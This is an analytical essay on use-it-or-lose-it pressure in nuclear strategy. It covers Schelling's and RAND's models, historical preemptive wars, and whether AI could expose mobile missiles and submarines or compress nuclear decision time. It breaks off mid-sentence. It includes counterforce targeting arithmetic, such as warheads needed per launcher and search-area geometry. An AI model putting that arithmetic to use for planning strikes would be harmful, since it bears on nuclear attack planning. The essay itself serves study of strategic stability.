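# Use-it-or-lose-it pressures and AI threats to strategic stability

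## Why would a vulnerable force tempt its owner to strike first?

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a weapon or other asset early because an enemy may soon destroy it. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where it helps to explain how two states that both prefer peace might still go to war. If one state fears losing its missiles, it may consider firing them first, and the other, knowing this, may consider firing even earlier. Analysts now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will increase this danger, either by exposing hidden weapons or by rushing decision-makers.

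The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the classic version of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), where he asked whether two rational players could become victims of their own expectations about each other. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), in which he imagines taking a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Either may fire in self-defence, even though the other was only thinking of self-defence.

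A nuclear power has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an enemy's first strike. This capability lets it risk waiting. But if its missiles and bombers are exposed to counterforce attack (attack aimed at an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities), it has to consider that by waiting it may lose the ability to retaliate at all.

Several kinds of stability depend on how vulnerable each side's forces are. First-strike stability means that neither side can attack first without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability is broader and means that a crisis does not itself push either side to escalate or attack, whether because of exposed weapons, bad information or stress. Strategic stability is broader still. It means that rivals have no significant incentive to take provocative steps, and it includes arms-race stability,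 in which neither side has much to gain by rushing to build more weapons. Usage varies a good deal. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* cites the nuclear analyst James Acton's complaint that people who want to redefine strategic stability have never agreed on a definition.

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. It launches a preventive attack when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. The preventive motive also appears in the argument over a race to advanced AI.

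In the burglar story, each party can surprise the other, but use-it-or-lose-it pressure in the strict sense needs only one vulnerable party. Schelling also warned that too great a capacity to surprise an enemy may induce that enemy to strike first to avoid being disarmed. Even if the secure side has good intentions, it then has a new reason to worry, because its rival has a motive to attack.

### Schelling's game

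In Schelling's model, each side has two choices, so there are four possible outcomes. In each cell, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| **A attacks** | h, −h | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. As long as h is below 1, even a successful surprise attack is worth less to the attacker than peace, so neither side has a basic reason to start a war.

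The trouble enters through P, the probability that a side attacks when it should not. Schelling leaves the cause open: a leader may be irrational, may secretly prefer war, or may launch by accident. Suppose State B means to hold back but attacks anyway with probability P. If A attacks, it can expect (1 − P)h. If A holds back, it can expect (1 − P) − Ph. Set one against the other, cancel the Ph that appears on both sides, and restraint pays only while

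P < 1 − h.

In Schelling's example, h is 0.5, so the limit is also 0.5. When P is 0.2 for each side, joint restraint is worth 0.64 to each, while attacking a rival who means to hold back is worth 0.4. When P is 0.8 for each side, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both sides attack.

Schelling's game did not produce the effect he had set out to show, in which fear compounds and a modest chance of attack grows with each step of "he thinks we think he'll attack". If both values of P lie below the limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, and the chance of war stays where it started. If either value lies above the limit, the endangered side attacks, its rival foresees this and attacks too, and war is certain. Letting the players move in turn over many rounds gives the same result. Fear does compound if people respond to it as nervous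 people do, by becoming more likely to shoot instead of choosing the best course. Schelling built a second model, of warning systems and false alarms, on that assumption.

The reassuring half of this result depends on two assumptions. First, Schelling supposes that players who both rank peace highest will settle on it. But mutual attack is also self-consistent in the game, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (0) than by waiting (−h), and he concedes that his assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise. Second, the game assumes that both sides know both values of P exactly, whereas governments in a crisis have to guess at them.

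Vulnerability comes in through a footnote. Let Q be the chance that a first strike actually catches the enemy's forces. A surprise attack is then worth only Qh on average, and when the two sides are equally exposed the limit becomes

P < 1 − Qh.

A hypothetical example shows how much the limit can depend on Q. If h is 0.9 and the forces on both sides are hard to catch, with Q at 0.2, the limit is 0.82. If a new sensor or more accurate missile raises Q to 0.9, the limit falls to 0.19. A P of 0.2 was below the old limit but is above the new one, so it now leads to attack, even though neither side has become more hostile or careless.

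Schelling concluded from this that a state whose reliability is in doubt should want to be bad at surprise attack and should, if necessary, pay to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

Schelling's footnote also gives a rule for unequal cases, such as when only one side is exposed. Restraint holds while P/(1 − P) is smaller than the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly holding back. If h stays at 0.9, and the exposed side faces a Q of 0.9 while its own strike has a Q of only 0.2, the exposed side holds back while P is below about 0.50 and the secure side while P is below about 0.51. One-sided exposure therefore still lowers the limit well below 0.82, but in this game it is much less dangerous than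 exposure on both sides. The exposed state has much to lose by waiting but little to gain by striking first, and its rival has the reverse. A technology that exposes both arsenals at once gives each state both motives to strike first.

### Putting a number on the temptation

Three decades later, analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the US Air Force, tried to measure this temptation for the actual American and Soviet arsenals. RAND's 1989 report *First-Strike Stability*, by retired general Glenn Kent and researcher David Thaler, says such stability depends on whether either superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. Kent described the report's origins in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. In the usual account of deterrence, leaders compared attacking with leaving things as they were. Kent thought that in a deep crisis they might no longer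 believe things could stay as they were, and would compare striking first with striking second.

For each side, the cost of a nuclear war is

C = D(own) + λ[1 − D(enemy)],

where D is the fraction of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts the damage a side fails to inflict, and λ, which Kent set at 0.3, makes that matter less than damage suffered. If each side loses 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The index of first-strike stability multiplies two ratios:

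[C(first)/C(second)] for the United States × [C(first)/C(second)] for the Soviet Union.

An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first rather than second. An index of 0 means that one side could strike first and suffer no harm. In two invented cases, both sides have identical arsenals. In the first, the side that strikes first destroys 90 percent of its enemy's assets but loses 85 percent of its own, because most of the enemy's weapons survive to retaliate, and the index is about 0.87. In the second, a better counterforce strike cuts the attacker's own loss to 50 percent, and the index drops to about 0.25.

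In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged first-strike stability "currently robust" under the actual arsenals of the 1980s, but warned that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. A defence too thin to stop a full first strike may still stop the depleted retaliation of a country that has already been hit, which rewards striking first. An earlier version of the work, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), found that the types of weapon and how they are based matter more than the totals, so cutting arsenals could even reduce stability. For instance, having fewer submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea would leave fewer weapons out of reach.

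Kent's memoir reports a finding that the team chose not to emphasise: some cheating on arms treaties would raise the index, because the enemy cannot target weapons it cannot locate. The memoir also argues that leaders should regard an early alert in a crisis as stabilising, since bombers ready to take off and submarines at sea are harder to destroy. The formula supports that conclusion, but acting on it is risky because an enemy may read the alert as preparation for attack, which in Schelling's terms raises its estimate of P. Kent knew that the index left such things out. He treated first-strike stability as one part of crisis stability, thought the rest impossible to quantify, and used the index mainly to compare different sets of forces.

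Davis (1989), another RAND analyst, concluded in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that studies of first-strike stability usually give the vulnerability of forces too much prominence. Davis wrote scenarios that ended plausibly in a first strike, compared them with research on errors of judgement, and sorted the reasons a leader might have for striking. Most of the reasons involved desperation and fatalism more than calculation. The dangerous beliefs were that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy would almost certainly go first. Davis acknowledged that no one can validate models of leaders' decisions against real first strikes. Still, this account fits fairly well with the one based on vulnerability. Exposed missiles are far more dangerous in the hands of a leader who already believes that war is coming, and in Schelling's game, too,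 a high Q does harm only when P is also high enough.

### When a state can also give way

The players in Schelling's model can only attack or hold back, but a government in a crisis can usually also concede the disputed issue. If conceding would be less harmful than even a well-timed nuclear war, striking first is no longer the least bad choice, however vulnerable the missiles are. Leaders lose this alternative only if they believe a concession would not prevent the enemy's attack.

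In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) identified four general conditions under which a crisis among players who choose their moves carefully is completely stable, even though striking first carries an advantage. A first-strike advantage is therefore not enough by itself to make a crisis unstable, and Powell argued that the standard logic focuses too narrowly on it. "Stability and the lack of control", a chapter in Powell's 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, extends the result from two nuclear superpowers to any number, M. The crisis stays completely stable if leaders would strike first only when they believe the chance of war exceeds (M − 1)/M.

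With two powers, that threshold is one half. A number like this matters because only one state can strike first, so the two cannot both be right to think the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. At least one must therefore fall below the threshold and hold its fire, and its rival, seeing this, has nothing to preempt. This reasoning works only if every attack is a deliberate choice and both sides judge the odds correctly. Schelling's P is the chance of an attack that nobody reasoned their way into, so Powell's reassurance and Schelling's warning can both be right about different crises.

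Bargaining theory gives a related condition. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise the political scientist James Fearon's point that bargaining breaks down if the advantage of striking first is large enough, because at least one side cannot credibly promise not to attack. In the simplest version, let f be State A's chance of winning if A strikes first and s its chance if State B does. A settlement that both prefer to attacking exists only if f − s is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Secure second-strike forces make those costs so large that the condition almost always holds. Vulnerable forces make it harder to meet because they widen the gap between f and s and reduce the retaliation an attacker has to fear. Outside the nuclear case, first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the costs of war, according to Game Theory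 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*, so preemptive wars should be rare.

### What the historical record shows

Preemptive wars are rare, by the best-known count. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1980 and found only three that qualified as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. His main explanation was political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose outside support. This fear weighed on Israel's government when it decided against a preemptive strike in October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Leaders who see a crisis becoming explosive may also work to calm it.

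Two of the three cases are in dispute. In the familiar account of July 1914, Europe's general staffs had tied their war plans to railway timetables and each feared being a few days late, so one country's mobilisation forced the next. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer argue that German leaders were willing to fight and preferred to do so before Russia finished its military reforms around 1917. On their view, the war was preventive, or simply wanted. Fearon's 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, acknowledges this as an important school. The dispute matters for the theory itself, because Schelling's generation had 1914 in mind, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* criticises that generation for a simplistic reading of the past.

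The Six-Day War seems closer to the model. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, sent away the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Both air forces depended on exposed airfields, so whichever side attacked first could destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. On the morning of 5 June, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force. In Schelling's notation, Q was very high, but P is disputed. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations in Sinai did not prove that an attack was coming. If Begin was right, Israel acted at least partly to stop its position from getting worse, which makes the case closer to prevention.

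Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached a much higher count. Of 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, Lindley estimated that between 19 and 33 percent were preemptive or preventive, with 29 percent as the best estimate. Standard databases label some states "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the existing order. When a state without that label attacked one that had it, Lindley inferred that the attacker acted out of fear. Fifteen wars fit this pattern, and eleven more possibly did. As a check, Lindley compared the two sides' strength. The fifteen attackers had on average 45 percent of the combined power, compared with 70 percent for revisionist states that attacked contented ones, which suggests that the fifteen had some motive other than easy opportunity.

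Lindley admits that the rule has awkward results, such as counting the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive, with the United States as initiator. A larger problem is that the databases don't record how imminent a threat was, so the count cannot separate preemption from prevention. Reiter's three and Lindley's 29 percent are therefore compatible. Only fear of an imminent attack is classic use-it-or-lose-it pressure, and it may start very few wars even if fear of a worse future starts many. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's files, disputes the view that either kind of war is unusual.

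It is unclear how far this record applies to nuclear weapons, since almost all of these wars were fought without them and no nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear first strike on another. The record does count against the view that a first-strike advantage reliably leads to an attack, because governments have often had such an advantage and not used it. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not exploit it, which *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes mainly to moral aversion to starting a war. But Reiter and Lindley counted wars, and nobody has a comparable list of crises in which one side's forces were exposed and no attack followed. Without such a list, we cannot say how often exposure leads to attack.

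Nuclear weapons also make striking first worse than in any earlier war if even a few enemy warheads survive, but waiting may mean losing the country. A leader may have minutes to decide, whereas the general staffs of 1914 had days. In Trager's (2024) model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply lowers the probability of conventional war. If real states behave this way, the most unstable pairs will rarely have the clashes that would test their stability, leaving little evidence about the danger. Research on the crises that did occur is little help, since *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that different studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect on outcomes, a limited effect or a substantial one. Powell (2003) writes that the later Cold War may be a poor guide to a crisis between the United States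 and a new nuclear state, or between India and Pakistan. In each of those pairs at least one arsenal is small, and a small arsenal is the one an attacker could most plausibly hope to destroy completely.

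## Can AI find the nuclear forces that are meant to survive a first strike?

States protect nuclear missiles by hardening or hiding them. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that can survive all but a close hit, but it cannot move and the enemy usually knows where it is. More accurate warheads have made silos far less safe. Blast weakens so quickly with distance that halving a warhead's typical miss distance is about as effective as making the warhead eight times more powerful. AI adds little to the search for silos, so the debate about AI is mostly about hidden missiles. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, which move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting. The major nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines that can stay submerged for months, and Britain keeps its whole arsenal on them.

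To destroy these forces, an attacker must detect an object, identify it as a real missile carrier, track it as it moves, and hit it before it goes somewhere else. It must do this to nearly the whole force at about the same time, because the survivors can retaliate. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each target, and each attempt is independent, it has a 59 percent chance of destroying all of 5 targets but only about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying all of 50. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 50, it would need a 99.8 percent chance against each one.

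### The RAND workshops

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND paper, was the first full statement of the worry that AI could find the nuclear forces meant to survive a first strike. It reports on three workshops held in May and June 2017, where 16, 19 and 15 participants, mostly from nuclear security and AI, tried to judge what AI might do by 2040.

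Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought that finding hidden launchers would remain too hard, because the data are poor and decoys too convincing. "Alarmists" thought AI would expose existing forces or upset the nuclear balance in some other way. "Subversionists" stressed that an enemy can easily fool an AI system, which could help either side. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. The group that disagreed, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that generate realistic fakes, expected states to use such methods to hide their launchers.

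These were the judgements of a small sample of experts about a distant date. Geist and Lohn suspected that the sample under-represented the Complacents, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their profession. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but not on how or why.

The report's best-known claim is that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A government that thinks its missiles are exposed feels use-it-or-lose-it pressure even if it is wrong. Players in Schelling's game also act on the Q they believe in. Geist and Lohn suggested that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works.

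They cite Russia as evidence that beliefs can affect nuclear policy. Fearing American counterforce weapons and missile defences, Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, reinvested in heavy silo-based missiles and leaned towards launching during an attack. These choices suggest that fear can change a state's forces before anyone has shown that the threat is real. They are weaker evidence about AI, because it was only one of several American technologies that worried Russia.

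The report also describes ways AI could make deterrence more stable. Better warning systems could produce fewer false alarms, better intelligence could make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and AI could help verify treaties. Participants thought the riskiest time would be just after a new AI capability appeared, when errors and misunderstandings would be most likely.

### Mobile launchers and the problem of flight time

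Geist and Lohn drew on a RAND model of sensors, image processing, weapon speeds and blast radii to examine whether an attacker could find and destroy missile trucks. With a Trident missile that takes ten minutes to arrive, an attacker needs three W88 warheads (475 kilotons each) or five W76 warheads (100 kilotons each) to cover one launcher. With accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by, one or two warheads are enough. The underlying research is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

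The reason for the difference is simple geometry. If a truck can drive in any direction at speed v, then t hours after the last sighting it may be anywhere in an area of

π(vt)².

At 40 km/h, a truck can travel 6.7 km in ten minutes, so it may be anywhere within an area of about 140 square km. After three minutes, the area is only about 13 square km. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier, but the area still grows with the square of the time.

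AI can shorten part of that time. If human analysts took 20 minutes to find the truck in a satellite image and the missile then flew for ten, the truck would have had 30 minutes to move, and the area would be about 1,260 square km. Instant image recognition would cut the area to about a ninth of that, or 140 square km, but it can't shorten the missile's flight. To do better, the attacker has to move its weapons closer, update their course in flight or give them sensors good enough to find the truck at the end.

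Moving closer is also dangerous. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might destroy a launcher, and a threat to use them is more believable than a nuclear threat. Geist and Lohn warned that a state that saw such forces gathering around its borders might conclude it was in a "use it or lose it" situation. The attacker would also feel pressure, because each chance to strike would last only minutes.

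AI is better suited to finding the trucks in the first place. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the problem in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" Winter-Levy said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a classifier.

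The classifier's usefulness depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. Among 100 launchers and a million other large vehicles, a classifier that spots 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles. If better AI cut the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000, it would flag 99 launchers and only about ten other vehicles. That could make an attack feasible, since targeting each flagged vehicle with three W88s would take about 330 warheads.

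Now suppose the defender adds 300 decoys that the system cannot tell from launchers. The attacker then has about 400 objects to hit and needs about 1,200 warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also discuss other countermeasures, citing work by the physicist Thomas MacDonald. The defender can hang netting over roads, move trucks at night or under cloud, and drive them faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area the attacker must cover. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites, though doing so in a crisis would be provocative.

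Some countermeasures exploit weaknesses in the AI. Researchers have made classifiers give images any label they chose by altering the images too slightly for people to notice. A defender might also behave misleadingly in peacetime so that the enemy trains its system on false patterns. Geist and Lohn thought such methods might restore a state's trust in its second-strike capability. But a missile crew has to alter a truck and its surroundings, not the pixels of an image as in those experiments. The crew also cannot find out whether the trick has worked, because the enemy will not reveal what its system detected.

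### Could the oceans become transparent?

A submarine is harder to find than a truck because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies therefore rely mainly on sound. Passive sonar listens without giving away the listener's position, but it has a short range against a quiet target. Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes, but a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine.

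In *Undersea Nuclear Forces*, Stefanick (2025) collected published estimates for the main methods of detecting submarines. The sonar figures come from a Chinese study of how well American systems could find submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa.

| Method | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listening array towed by a ship | Slow submarine at 1–6 km, fast one at 3–49 km | Quiet targets, ocean noise |
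| Long listening array on the seabed | Slow submarine at 5–63 km, fast one at 50–90 km | Fixed position, vulnerable cables |
| Magnetic sensor | Submarine at about 1 km | Signal fades with the cube of distance |
| Electric-field sensor | Submarine at tens of metres | Natural background noise |
| Laser on a satellite | Possibly objects in the upper ocean | Cloud, laser power, decoys |
| Radar on a satellite | Surface traces of fast, shallow submarines | Few traces from slow, deep ones |

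The strait is about 250 km wide, so even the best of these sensors would cover only part of it. Some developers claim that new quantum magnetic sensors could detect a submarine at 6 km. The signal fades with the cube of distance, so it is 216 times weaker at 6 km than at 1 km. A sensor sensitive enough to detect it would also be easy to fool with a decoy.

Stefanick illustrates the scale of the search with a calculation whose assumptions favour the hunter. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in three million square km of sea, roughly the area where Russia or China might keep their missile submarines. Each hunter moves at 10 km/h and detects every target within 10 km on either side, so together they sweep 2,000 square km an hour. If the targets stay still, the search takes 63 days. If they move, they can enter water that the hunters have already searched, and it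 takes about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding all five is 77 percent after 180 days, but only about 10 percent after 60 days.

AI could shorten the search by increasing the detection range. Doubling the range to 20 km would be a remarkable advance and would halve the search time. The hunters would still need about three months to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single moving submarine, and the defender could spend that time looking for them. American submarines patrol an area about ten times larger than the one in this calculation.

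Underwater drones have trouble communicating, which makes it hard to use them to track submarines over large areas. A drone that trails a submarine eventually runs low on energy and must hand over to another one nearby. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 km, which he considers generous, since a signal that loud might alert the submarine. Keeping a replacement within range everywhere in an area of ten million square km would then take about 100,000 drones, or 400,000 if the range were 5 km.

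AI mainly offers better processing of the sounds that sensors record. A sonar system has to distinguish the faint sounds of submarines from noise. If operators make it more sensitive, it misses fewer submarines but produces more false alarms, and too many false alarms make tracking impossible. Neural networks can classify sounds better than older methods when they have enough suitable training data, and the most successful systems combine them with models of ocean physics. Their performance still falls when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Stefanick expects the defender to gain more, because it can record its home waters for years with fixed sensors.

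The newest detailed assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found that of the technologies in this debate, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve submarine detection, and that the improvement is incremental. According to an earlier summary of the study, quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. The judgement on AI rests on unclassified work, so it could underestimate AI if there has been a secret breakthrough.

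The sea is also changing, mostly in ways that help submarines hide. In simulations of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming reduces the range of acoustic detection in most areas. Shipping is also adding noise to the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines.

Other forecasters expect the opposite. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden may become "insuperable". In 2025, the engineer David Stupples wrote for City St George's, University of London, that AI and networks of drones could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, says that AI and other technologies can already track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines. Bracken's example is a car insurer that tracks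 drivers through a phone app. This example is a poor guide to submarines because the drivers agree to carry a transmitter, while a submarine's crew tries to avoid emitting any signals.

China is investing in ways to detect submarines. Graham and Singer, in *China's Burgeoning Undersea Sensor Net Aims to Turn the Ocean Transparent*, describe a planned network with five layers, from the seabed to space. Chinese articles say such a system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Such a network may do more to protect China's own missile submarines near home than to find American ones in the open ocean.

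Submarines have been vulnerable before, though, even without AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often follow Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. An American admiral later recalled that "we could do a body count" of them. Trailing a submarine from its port avoids the long search, and Stefanick considers it the most plausible method today. Trailing has become harder as Russian and Chinese submarines have grown quieter, and the United States has fewer attack submarines for the task, about 50 compared with 96 in 1985. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would need many of them elsewhere.

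### Who is winning, the hunter or the hider?

The argument that attackers are gaining an advantage is older than the current interest in AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut concealment, making arsenals far harder to secure than they used to be. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their argument to American missile submarines.

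The evidence supports Lieber and Press on silos and partly supports them on trucks, where plenty of images already exist and AI can speed up the search. On submarines, it favors their critics. A state with several kinds of force is safer than it would be with only the weakest of them, because an attacker has to defeat them all at once.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize this requirement. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. There is good reason to think the president would not, given the consequences of an error.

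This complicates Geist and Lohn's point about perception. An attacker needs to be almost certain that its system works before it is tempted to strike, but the mere possibility that it works may frighten the defender long before then. If the attacker's forces are secure, the defender gains little by striking first. It is more likely to add missiles, disperse them early in a crisis or prepare to launch them faster, and each of these can alarm the other side.

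Geist has since emphasised how AI can help the side hiding its forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts his argument that AI may become a "fog of war machine", improving deception so much that deterrence holds. AI could, for example, generate a signal that imitates a submarine or a launcher. The gain may be modest for submarines, since a navy can already play a recording of one through an underwater loudspeaker.

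The biggest disagreement is about speed. Nearly every argument for survivability assumes that defenders will have time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could change the balance, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities might do so. AI might also invent a new method of detection, but a network of satellites or ocean sensors would take time to build, and rivals would probably notice the construction. Software that extracts more from existing sensors could spread much faster and with less warning, so a sudden advance is more likely to expose truck-mounted missiles than submarines.

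Small arsenals are easier to target than large ones. By Geist and Lohn's figures, 36 W88 warheads could cover a dozen mobile launchers, provided the attacker had just located every one, while a hundred launchers would take 300. Small nuclear powers may also have few or no submarines, which leaves an attacker with fewer problems to solve at once. *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia*, published by South Asian Voices, applies Lieber and Press's argument to India and Pakistan. Because the two countries share a border, missile flight times are short and launchers have less time to move, so better tracking could matter more there than between the United States and China.

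Even so, a small and exposed arsenal may deter an attack. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports the optimists' view that a small chance of retaliation can be enough. An attacker with a 59 percent chance of destroying all five of an enemy's missiles faces a 41 percent chance that at least one will survive. Few governments would accept that risk in peacetime, but one that already expected a nuclear attack might.

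Geist and Lohn noted that the United States wanted to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and that Russia and China feared the same technology would eventually threaten their own. A large power may therefore enlarge its arsenal even in response to a system that could never disarm it.

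## Does AI in warning and command systems leave less time to decide?

A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them while the enemy's warheads are still in flight, which strategists call launch under attack. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure then comes with a deadline, because the missiles have to leave their silos before the warheads arrive. Such a launch depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces.

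A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The times below are rough, and the last column shows AI's role as of late 2026.

| Step | Minutes after launch | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket | 1–2 | Semi-automated detection; work on software to reject false tracks |
| Operators check the warning and alert the president | 2–10 | Planned tools to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data |
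| The president hears the options and decides | 10–20 | Possible influence through AI-assisted intelligence |
| The order reaches the crews and the missiles leave | 20–25 | No known role in the decision to fire; some use in network security |
| Enemy warheads land | 30 | None |

The president would therefore have about 10 minutes to decide. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave no time.

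Most of the known work on AI in NC3 concerns detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from many sources and find connections that analysts might miss. AI could also detect a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its output for an attack.

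AI may affect a president's decision sooner through ordinary intelligence than through the warning system. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and giving nuclear operations lower priority. But a president who hears of a possible attack will interpret the news in light of that intelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person depends on AI assessments or needs AI to keep up.

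No government has said that it lets a computer decide to fire nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the closest known case, a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Dead Hand may have eased the pressure to fire early, since Soviet leaders could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that others could retaliate if they were killed.

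### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rockets.

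Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the officers above him might also have doubted the report. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very tense.

Agahi argues that AI may lack the political and military context for this kind of judgement. Given the facts, a current language model could probably make Petrov's argument about the five missiles. Knowing when to trust the model would be harder, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to test it on.

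More accurate software would also change how people respond to the false alarms that remain. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 1,000. A warning system catches 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm once every 100 days. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 percent, so an officer has good reason to doubt it. If AI cuts false alarms to one every 10,000 days, that chance rises to about 91 percent.

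If a warning system produced a hundredth as many false alarms, leaders would be much more likely to act on one. If the chance that they launch in response to an alarm rose from 0.5 percent to 90 percent, the overall risk of a mistaken launch would nearly double, even with fewer false alarms.

### How one side's caution can alarm the other

Schelling's second model centers on the trade-off between missing an attack and raising a false alarm. Fear can compound in this model, unlike in his payoff game, because a frightened government makes its warning system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake.

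If a side raises its chance of recognising a real attack in time without changing its equipment, it also raises the chance that a false alarm will lead it to attack. A commander who demands less evidence before treating a radar signal as a bomber will miss fewer bombers but mistake more seagulls for them.

The best setting also depends on the rival. Let P₂ be the chance that the rival attacks when it should not, whether irrationally or because of its own false alarm, and let R₂ be the rival's chance of recognising an attack. As before, h is the value of a successful surprise attack when peace is worth 1. Each side does best where

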